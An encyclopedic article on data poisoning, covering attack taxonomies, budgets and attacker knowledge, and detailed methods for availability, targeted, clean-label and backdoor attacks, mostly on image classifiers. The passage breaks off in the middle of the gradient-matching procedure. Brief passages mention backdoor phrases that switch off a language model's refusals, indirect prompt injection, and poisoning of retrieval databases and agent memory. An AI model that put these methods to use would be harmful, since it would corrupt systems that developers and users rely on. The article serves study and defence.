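# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning training sets

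## What data poisoning is and how attacks are classified

Data poisoning is an attack that corrupts a machine learning model by tampering with its training data. The attacker adds or alters some training examples, called poisoned samples, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them. The result may be a spam filter that blocks ordinary mail, an image classifier that misclassifies one particular photograph, or a language model that behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase. The attacker does not have to break into the computers that run the model.

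Dataset builders need so much data that they collect it from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that this is the opposite of ordinary computer security, which keeps outsiders away with firewalls, passwords and encryption.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker gets in

A model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters or weights. In the standard supervised case each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output lies from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

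$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A planted example enters the training loss in the same way as an honest one. For example, when a model consists of a single number fitted to a set of readings with squared loss, the best fit is the average of the readings. If 99 readings average 0 and an attacker adds one reading of 1,000, the fitted value moves to 10. If the developer discards any reading above 50, the attacker can raise the fitted value to only 0.5. The damage therefore depends on how many samples the attacker controls and how extreme each one can be.

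Language models learn the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, because the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers first train the model on a huge, general collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses much smaller sets of model answers and human ratings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which nobody reads in full before training.

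Attackers can reach the data at several points. During collection, they can post corrupted material on the web for scrapers to pick up, or send it directly to a system that gathers user contributions. Labelling is vulnerable when crowd workers or machines do it. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, where antivirus engines supply the label. Storage is vulnerable because many public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a listed domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. Attackers can also corrupt the data used to update a model. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors because sensor readings drift over time, and Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later treats the real attack as normal. Post-training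 is also vulnerable, since developers may deliberately collect instructions and ratings from many people.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Suppose the developer has clean data $D$ and the attacker contributes poisoned samples $D_p$, chosen from the set $\mathcal{C}$ of poisons that the attacker can afford and hide. Write $L$ for the average training loss and $A$ for whatever the attacker wants to make large. The attacker's problem is then

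$$\max_{D_p\in\mathcal{C}}\ A\big(\theta^{*}(D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}(D_p)\in\arg\min_{\theta} L(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The attacker chooses the poison in anticipation of the developer's ordinary training run. Optimisation theorists call this a bilevel problem, in which the attacker's choice is the outer problem and the training run is the inner problem.

Different choices of $A$ give different attacks. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the main ones in this form in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. If the attacker wants to ruin the model in general, $A$ is the loss on clean validation examples, which the attacker maximises while training minimises the training loss. An attacker who wants errors on chosen inputs instead minimises the loss on clean validation examples, to keep the model's ordinary accuracy intact, plus the loss on the chosen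 inputs, measured against the labels the attacker wants them to get. Because the attacker and the training process both minimise a loss in this case, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes targeted poisoning as a min-min problem. A backdoor attack minimises the same sum, but the chosen inputs carry a trigger.

Solving the problem is expensive because the poison affects $A$ only through the trained parameters. To score one candidate poison exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it. To improve the candidate by following a gradient, the attacker must also know how the trained parameters shift when a poisoned input $x_p$ shifts. At a minimum the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and for a smooth loss with a single minimum, differentiating that condition gives

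$$\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial x_p}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^{2}L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the parameters. $H$ has one row and one column per parameter. That is manageable for a small classifier and hopeless for a network with billions of weights, which in any case has no single minimum: different starting weights and a different order of examples lead training to different places.

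The usual way round this is to simulate a few steps of training and differentiate back through them, which uses a lot of memory. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the 2017 method that first applied this idea to poisoning had to craft its samples one at a time, and its inventors used it only on a single-layer network. MetaPoison, from 2020, crafted all the samples together and worked on realistic networks, but it needed many GPUs. Many attacks skip the optimisation and follow a rule of thumb, such as stamping a fixed pattern on some images and relabelling them.

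A second difficulty is that the attacker usually has neither the developer's clean data nor the details of the training run, and so cannot write down the inner problem at all, even with unlimited computing power. Attackers commonly train a surrogate model on similar data, design the poison against it, and hope that the poison transfers to the victim's model. This hope is reasonable when the victim starts from a well-known public pretrained model, since the attacker can download the same one. There is less reason to expect transfer otherwise. In a benchmark that Goldblum and colleagues discuss, one popular family of targeted attacks was brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings. Attackers can partly compensate by crafting the poison against many surrogates at once.

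### Classifying attacks by goal

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They take three of the goals from general computer security. An availability breakdown makes a system useless to its users, an integrity violation makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information. For generative models they add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Poisoning mainly serves the first two goals, though a backdoor phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals would enable misuse.

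A classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs can illustrate four kinds of poisoning attack that are useful to distinguish.

- In an **availability attack**, also called indiscriminate poisoning, the poisoned samples shift the boundary between the two classes so that the classifier misreads signs in general.
- A **targeted attack** leaves the boundary almost where it was, apart from a small dent around one particular stop sign, which the classifier now takes for a speed limit.
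- A **subpopulation attack** causes errors on a whole group of inputs, for instance all stop signs in snow, including ones that the attacker has never seen.
- A **backdoor** makes the classifier misread any stop sign that carries a trigger. The trigger may be a small sticker, a faint pattern across the whole image or, for a face recogniser, a pair of sunglasses. In text it can be a word or phrase.

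Availability attacks are the easiest to notice because they lower the model's accuracy on the developer's routine tests. A model poisoned by one of the other three types can still pass those tests. For these types, researchers therefore report both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Other taxonomies classify attacks differently. Both Vassilev and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues treat subpopulation attacks as a type of targeted poisoning. Cinà and colleagues also classify attacks by whether the attacker needs one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer, and by whether the victim trains from scratch, fine-tunes an existing model or has an outside firm do all the training. A dishonest outside firm would have good reason to plant a backdoor but little reason to mount an availability attack,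 because the customer would reject an inaccurate model on delivery. Goldblum and colleagues mainly distinguish attacks that require control of only the training data from those that also require control of the input at the time of use. Backdoors fall into the second group and all other attacks into the first.

The surveys also differ on whether to include violating privacy as an aim of poisoning. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues left it out of their scheme because they knew of no poisoning attack with that aim. The NIST taxonomy, however, cites work in which poisoned samples helped an attacker infer confidential properties of the rest of the training set.

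### Control, budget and knowledge

How much an attacker can achieve depends on which parts of a training example they control. An attacker who controls only the labels can flip them, for example by changing "spam" to "not spam". An attacker who controls only the inputs has to work with labels that other people or programs assign, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call a label limit. Clean-label attacks work under this restriction, and every poisoned sample has a label that a human checker would accept. For example, a picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog", but tiny changes to its pixels alter what the model learns from it. An attacker who controls both inputs and labels is in the strongest position.

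An attacker may also be able to insert new samples but not edit or delete anyone else's. NIST's category of "training data control" covers both inserting and modifying samples, but insertion alone is the natural assumption for an outsider who posts content on the web. In language model pretraining, the distinction between controlling inputs and controlling labels mostly doesn't apply, because each word is the label for the words before it and anyone who writes a document in the corpus supplies both.

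The poisoning budget is how much the attacker may corrupt, given as a number of samples $N$ or a share of the data $\varepsilon$. If the attacker adds $N$ samples to $n$ clean ones, $\varepsilon = N/(n+N)$. The two measures can give very different impressions. Cinà and colleagues, writing mostly about image classifiers, count anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison. In 2025, researchers planted a backdoor in a language model with 250 documents, about 0.00016% of its training tokens. A budget should also come with a limit on how far each sample may differ from a normal one. Some clean-label availability attacks change every image imperceptibly but need access to a large part of the training set. Cinà and colleagues consider this a very demanding assumption when the data comes from many independent contributors.

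Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers use the white-box case mainly to estimate the worst possible damage and to test defences under the hardest conditions. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the public interface reveals, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. Researchers don't always apply these labels in the same way. The survey by Cinà and colleagues classes poisoning through a surrogate model as black-box, while Vassilev and colleagues typically class it as grey-box, because the attacker has to know something about the victim's data or model to build a useful surrogate. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows the exact test input in advance, which earlier work had mostly left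 implicit. This matters because poison tuned to one photograph of a stop sign may well fail on another photograph of the same sign.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Poisoning changes what the model has learned. Several other attacks produce similar symptoms while the weights stay exactly as they were.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, for instance by adding faint noise to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. A backdoor attacker also alters the input, by adding a trigger, but the trigger works only because of earlier tampering with the training. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which presents a targeted attack on image classifiers, describes a trade-off between targeted and backdoor attacks. A targeted attacker must pick the target before training but needs no access afterwards. A backdoor attacker needs access at both stages but can act on images that did not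 exist when the model was trained.

Prompt injection feeds instructions to a language model through its input. In the direct form, the user types them. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in a web page or email that the model will process for someone else. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

The word "poisoning" is also commonly used for a related attack on retrieval systems, which look up documents in a database and add them to the model's input before it answers. Researchers have shown that a single planted document can steer such a system's answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning but classify it as indirect prompt injection. Planting text in the stored memory of an AI agent (a program in which a language model plans and takes actions) belongs in the same category. The effect can last for months,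 but it ends when someone deletes the text, whereas deleting a poisoned sample from a dataset doesn't fix a model that has already trained on it. However, if a developer later trains a model on the planted documents or on the agent's logs, the planted text becomes a poisoned sample.

Model poisoning changes a model's weights directly rather than through its training data. The attacker edits the parameters, publishes a doctored model for others to build on, or sends false updates to a federated learning system, in which many devices train one shared model. The NIST taxonomy separates model poisoning from data poisoning even when the outcome, such as a backdoor, is the same.

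### From spam filters to web-scale data

Around 2004, spammers were padding their messages with harmless words to get past statistical filters. This is evasion when the filter has finished training, but many filters kept learning from mail that users marked as spam, so the padding could also teach them to distrust ordinary words. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed a taxonomy whose basic division is between attacks that influence training, called causative, and attacks that only probe the finished system, called exploratory. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later survey, still uses these terms. Also in 2006, what Vassilev and colleagues regard as the first known poisoning attack targeted software that derived signatures of computer worms from suspicious network traffic. A related attack on such software, the "red herring", made it rely on features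 that the attacker would later drop. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes this attack as a forerunner of clean-label poisoning, because the attacker did not need to control any labels. These early attacks were designed for particular programs. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov treated poisoning as an optimisation problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, using gradients to compute harmful training points for a standard type of classifier. Targeted attacks and backdoors on neural networks followed in 2017. Since then, developers of large models have moved to training sets scraped from the open web, and an attacker with little money can control a fraction of some public datasets.

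## Lowering a model's overall accuracy

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into two classes by placing a threshold midway between the class means. The training set has 100 points of class A, all at 0, and 100 points of class B, spread evenly from 8 to 12. The means are 0 and 10, so the threshold is 5 and the classifier makes no mistakes. An attacker then adds ten points at 100, labelled A, which make up less than 5% of the resulting training set. The mean of A rises to 1,000/110, or about 9.1, and the threshold moves to about 9.5. The classifier now misclassifies the B points below the threshold, about 39% of that class.

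As in the earlier example of averaged readings, this availability attack depends on extreme values. If the developer rejects values above 12, the ten points can move the threshold only to about 5.5, and the classifier still classifies every clean point correctly. An attacker who can only change labels does no better, because relabelling the ten highest B points as A moves the threshold only to about 5.4. Attacks on real classifiers face similar limits and must also shift models more complicated than a pair of averages.

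### Flipping labels

*BadLabel* (2023) traces label-flipping attacks back to a 2010 experiment in which researchers labelled harmless emails as spam. Most early work then targeted support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM computes a score $f(x)$ for each input and predicts the class $+1$ or $-1$ from the score's sign. Training penalises each point by its hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, where $y$ is the label. A point beyond the margin on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss, and removing it would not change the trained SVM. The boundary depends only on the other points, called support vectors, which lie on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary.

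As a first approximation, the labels worth flipping belong to points deep inside their own class. Such a point has no influence on the decision boundary before the flip but a large loss afterwards, and training moves the boundary to reduce that loss. Flipping a point close to the boundary changes little because its loss is small under either label.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) found in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* that flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundary generally did less damage than choosing the flips as a group. One of their methods draws a random line through the data and favours flips that make the labels match the sides of that line, which rotates the boundary. Another looks for a set of labels that the SVM trained on clean data fits badly but a new SVM could fit well. Random flips tend to pull the boundary in different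 directions and cancel out.

Finding the exact best set of labels to flip is impractical, because there are more than $10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200 and the attacker would have to train an SVM to score each one. Xiao and colleagues therefore used approximate searches and assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm. On artificial data with a curved boundary between the classes, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. SVMs that can learn curved boundaries were sometimes easier to damage than linear ones, because well-chosen flips can bend the boundary as well as tilt it.

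### Optimising a single poisoned point

An attacker who controls the inputs can do more. The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues adds one point to an SVM's training set and improves it by gradient ascent:

1. Copy a training point from the class under attack and flip its label, for instance by labelling an image of a 7 as a 1.
2. Train the SVM with this point $x_c$ included, and add up its hinge loss on a separate validation set: $L(x_c)=\sum_k \max(0,\,1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k))$.
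3. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the pixels of $x_c$.
4. Move $x_c$ a small, fixed distance in that direction, update the SVM and repeat until the validation loss stops rising.

Step 3 requires knowing how the trained SVM changes when $x_c$ moves. When $x_c$ moves slightly, the training points that lie exactly on the margin must stay on it, and the influence of every other training point on the boundary stays fixed. These conditions form a small system of linear equations whose solution gives the shift in the boundary. The equations hold only while no point enters or leaves the margin, so the steps must be small. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep growing as $x_c$ moves away from the rest of the data, as in the threshold example, so Biggio and colleagues also limited how far $x_c$ could move.

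"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested its attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, using 100 training images for each pair. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the starting image's label without changing its pixels did much less damage. When the starting image was a 7, the attack straightened its bottom stroke until it looked more like a 1. The increase in error is large for poisoning about 1% of the training data, but the training sets were tiny, the attacker knew all of their contents, and the effect varied a lot between runs.

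### Differentiating through the training run

The method of Biggio and colleagues needs an exact solution to the training problem, which training a neural network doesn't produce. For a general model, it also needs the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which would have about 200 billion entries for a network with only 450,000 weights.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced the exact solution with $T$ ordinary training steps, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. They then worked backwards from the last step to the first to find how the poisoned input $x_p$ had affected the validation loss. The backward pass keeps two running quantities. The first, $d_\theta$, is the sensitivity of the final validation loss to the weights at the current step.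 The second, $d_x$, adds up the effect of the poisoned input over all the steps:

$$d_x \leftarrow d_x-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_p\,\partial\theta}\,d_\theta,\qquad d_\theta\leftarrow d_\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\,d_\theta$$

A computer can calculate both products from ordinary gradients without writing out the matrices. Storing the weights from every training step would still take too much memory, so the method recovers them by adding back each gradient step in reverse order. The attacker uses the final $d_x$ to adjust the poisoned input, then repeats the process.

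On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. Muñoz-González and colleagues also ran a small trial on a convolutional network, the usual design for images. Ten poisoned digits among 1,000 barely affected it, but the same number raised the error of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%. Poison designed against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

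### Why neural networks are harder to degrade

Neural networks can tolerate many random labelling errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled images to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and still trained a network to over 90% accuracy. With ten classes, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and about 10 went to each wrong class. The gradients from the wrong labels roughly cancel, which leaves a weak signal in favour of the right one. The network needs more clean data as the proportion of random labels rises. With ten random labels per clean one, 2,000 clean labels were enough for 90% accuracy, but with 50 per clean one it took 10,000. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that, given unlimited data, certain networks can reach the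 best possible accuracy as long as fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are random errors, where $K$ is the number of classes.

These results concern random errors, and an attacker can choose errors that do not cancel out. Large networks are probably also resistant because they can fit odd examples without changing their predictions elsewhere, whereas a linear classifier has only one boundary to move. In one experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, images of pure static with random labels did not reduce accuracy at any dose.

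Effective poison is also harder to design for a neural network. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) found that several earlier attacks did almost nothing to networks trained on the whole of MNIST. Back-gradient poisoning lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points after 2,153 hours of computation. The attacks' earlier success came partly from small training sets. With the poisoning share fixed at 3%, attacks became weaker as the training set grew.

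Lu and colleagues' own attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), trains a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones, thousands at a time. The images keep their correct labels, and most of the filters they tried barely reduced the damage. With three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, fell from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network fell by only 1.11 percentage points.

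### How much poison a given set of bad weights requires

Changing a network's weights directly can do far more damage. In one test, a change of limited size to the weights of the MNIST convolutional network cut its accuracy from 99% to 13%. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether poisoning could lead training to such weights. Let $\rho=N/n$ be the number of poisoned samples per clean sample, so that $\rho=1$ means that half the training set is poisoned. Training can settle at the target weights $w$ only if the total gradient there is zero:

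$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\rho\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients over the clean and the poisoned samples. The poison therefore has to cancel the gradient of the clean data. For logistic regression with two classes there is a limit to how much one sample can cancel. If $t=y\,w\cdot x$ measures how well the weights fit a sample, the part of its gradient that lies along $w$ contributes $-t/(1+e^{t})$, which is never below about $-0.278$. The limit exists because the loss flattens once the model fits a sample well. The attacker therefore needs at least

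$$\rho\ \geq\ \tau=\max\left(0,\ \frac{w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.278}\right)$$

Weights that misclassify much of the clean data tend to have a large $w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)$, and therefore a high threshold $\tau$. Below this threshold, no choice of poisoned samples can make training converge to those weights. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a sufficiently extreme sample can produce a gradient of any size.

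Gradient Canceling is an attack based on the same equation. It first picks damaging target weights, then adjusts the poisoned inputs until their gradient cancels that of the clean data as nearly as possible. Because the target stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model at every step. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points at $\rho=3\%$.

| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
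|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.11 | 5.54 |
| Gradient Canceling | 22.97 | 9.55 | 13.73 |

For ResNet-18, the estimated threshold for reaching the chosen target weights was 1.29 poisoned images per clean image. (This estimate uses the two-class formula. The bound that Lu and colleagues could prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large.) The attack still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points at 3% poisoning, far below either figure. An attacker who stays below the threshold thus cannot produce the target weights but may still do a lot of harm. Gradient Canceling also benefits from pixel values that never occur in clean images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the normal range, the drop in accuracy for the MNIST convolutional network shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points.

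Work on such attacks continues at a small scale. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that crafted samples still reduced a network's accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data. In a separate test, choosing which unaltered examples came first also lowered accuracy, although the network kept improving as training continued.

### Unlearnable examples

Data owners can use availability attacks to protect their own data. Someone who posts photographs online might alter them imperceptibly so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. Researchers call such altered data unlearnable examples. This use reverses the usual roles, so *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) treats the alteration as the defence and any attempt to learn from the data as the attack.

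Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added noise $\delta$ that makes the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{with every pixel changed by at most } 8/255$$

The noise makes each image so easy to classify that the model learns little from the image's real content. It learns to associate the noise with the label, so it fails on photographs without the noise. When Huang and colleagues altered all of CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from about 95% to 20% with separate noise for each image, and to 16% with one noise pattern per class, compared with 10% for guessing. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) produces such noise using only linear classifiers, which fits the view that the noise acts as a simple shortcut.

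The protection depends heavily on how much of the data is altered. With 80% of the images altered and 20% clean, accuracy was still about 87%, slightly better than the 84% from training on the clean images alone. One person's noise therefore has little effect on the model as a whole, though it can limit how much the model learns from that person's images. In a face recognition test with 50 protected people among more than 10,000 others, the model recognised the protected people 16% of the time and the others 86%. It could still often determine whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from everybody else.

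A developer who suspects such noise can also counter it with adversarial training, which perturbs each image during training in whatever way raises the loss most, so the model cannot rely on a faint pattern. Huang and colleagues found that this brought accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images back to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) then introduced noise designed to keep the loss low even under adversarial training. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) introduced a countermeasure that takes less computation than adversarial training. It fits a linear classifier to the altered images to find the simple patterns that predict the labels, then removes those patterns from every image before normal training. This gave over 80% accuracy on seven of the eleven kinds of unlearnable data tested. The method works less well on noise that a linear classifier cannot separate,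 according to *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024).

Newer noise resists adversarial training better. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on clean data. That loss is substantial, but the model has still clearly learned from the data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) presents noise that withstands both weak and strong adversarial training, whereas earlier methods tended to withstand only one. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a further weakness of unlearnable examples, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) adds another countermeasure. Developers have a lasting advantage because they can try every new countermeasure on images they have already downloaded,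 while owners can no longer change those copies.

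## Causing errors on chosen inputs or groups

The simplest way to make a classifier misclassify one photograph is to add that photograph to its training set under the wrong label. Because few other images resemble it, a large network can learn the wrong label with little change to its other predictions. On a test set of 10,000 images, one extra error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. But a person checking the labels would notice the mislabelled photograph, so most researchers studying targeted attacks look for ways to get the same effect with clean-label poison, whose labels appear correct.

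### Estimating the effect of one training sample

To use few samples, an attacker needs to know which ones affect the target most. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, give an estimate without retraining the model for every candidate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern classifiers. If an attacker adds one sample $z$ to $n$ others, the loss on a target $z_t$ changes by about

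$$-\frac{1}{n}\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Reading from the right, $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ is the pull of the new sample on the parameters, $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into an actual shift, and $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)$ measures how much the shift matters to the target. Samples that the model fits badly pull harder. $H^{-1}$ also magnifies shifts in directions where the training data vary little, since moving the parameters that way hardly raises the loss on other samples. This is another reason why a targeted attack can leave average accuracy intact.

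Koh and Liang avoid writing out $H$ by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)$ once and then combining the result with the gradient of each training sample.

Differentiating the estimate with respect to the pixels of a training image $z$ shows how to alter that image to raise the loss on the target. Koh and Liang tested this on a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, which they made by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained Inception v3 network on 1,800 images. The network originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Imperceptibly altering one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of those 591, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Each test image needed its own poison, and the attacker knew the whole training set. In a separate test, one altered training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog. That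 training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model's prediction was less confident for it than for any other training image.

The estimate is less reliable for deep networks, whose training loss has many minima. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that it can also be inaccurate for groups of samples, because a group can move the parameters a long way. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes influence-based attacks on deep networks as an open challenge. Defenders use the same estimate to look for harmful training data, and *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies it to toxic text in language model training sets. *f-INE* (2025) adapts the estimate to account for randomness in training. In a test with instructions that made a language model more negative about Joe Biden, over 60% of the poisoned instructions were among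 the 20% of samples it ranked most influential, compared with 44% for an earlier method.

### Colliding with the target's features

The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear classifier. It works on features, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the earlier layers compute from the image $x$. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to design poison directly, without estimating the effect of training. To make a network label a particular fish $x_t$ as a dog, the attacker starts with an ordinary dog picture $x_b$ and computes

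$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term moves the picture's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original, so that a human checker still labels it "dog". $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training rotates the boundary so that the poisoned picture falls on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

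Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same dog-and-fish task, again with only the last layer retrained, and succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, using one poisoned image for each. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The attacker needed the weights of the pretrained network but not the training data. The task was unusually favourable to the attacker, though, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

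A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer. Retraining changed the earlier layers until the poisoned image's features were typical of its class again, while the target's position in feature space stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues got around this with 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base picture and overlaid with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, using a small network that started from pretrained weights, this succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the desired label was "dog". For another pair of classes, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the time on those that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. These outliers are easier to misclassify because few images of their own class resemble them.

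### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on the attacker knowing $\phi$. Two networks trained on the same images compute different features, and a poisoned image that collides with the target in one may lie far from it in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, used several poisoned images to surround the target instead. The region that a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. If all the poisoned images fall in that region and the target lies among them, the target must fall in it too. The condition is

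$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi\big(x_p^{(j)}\big),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1$$

The poisoned images form the corners of a shape called a convex polytope, and they can be some distance from the target. To make the attack work on an unknown network, the attacker trains $m$ surrogates with features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and minimises the remaining gap in all of them:

$$\min_{c,\,x_p}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}\phi_i\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

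The pixel changes must stay below a fixed limit. The weights $c^{(i)}$ may differ between surrogates, so the target can be in a different part of the polytope for each one. Randomly switching off neurons in the surrogates while designing the poison also helps, because it approximates using a larger collection of networks.

Zhu and colleagues pretrained their victim models on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then retrained the last layer on 500 others. Five of the 500 (1%) were poisoned pictures of ships, intended to make the victim classify one frog as a ship. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight network designs, two of which were not among the surrogates. Feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. The polytope attack almost always failed when the victim retrained all its layers. Applying the same condition to several layers at once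 raised success rates above 60% for network designs that the attacker had used as surrogates, but GoogLeNet, whose design was quite different, remained hard to attack. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) improved the method by aiming for the middle of the polytope. Its success rate was about 50% higher for some victims, and it ran much faster.

### Matching gradients

Both feature-based methods assume that the victim starts from a pretrained network. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. The much cheaper method in *Witches' Brew* starts from the mislabelled photograph described at the beginning of this section. Such a photograph works because its gradient moves the weights towards the wrong answer at each training step. Correctly labelled images can have the same effect if their combined gradient points the same way. With $y'$ as the label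 the attacker wants and $\delta_i$ as the change to the $i$-th of $N$ poisoned images, the aim is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),y'\big)\ \approx\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Gradients vary greatly in size over a training run, so the method matches only their direction. Writing $g_t$ for the left side and $g_p$ for the right, the attacker minimises

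$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose $N$ training images that belong to class $y'$.
3. Adjust their pixels, within a small limit, to bring the two gradients into line.
4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best result.

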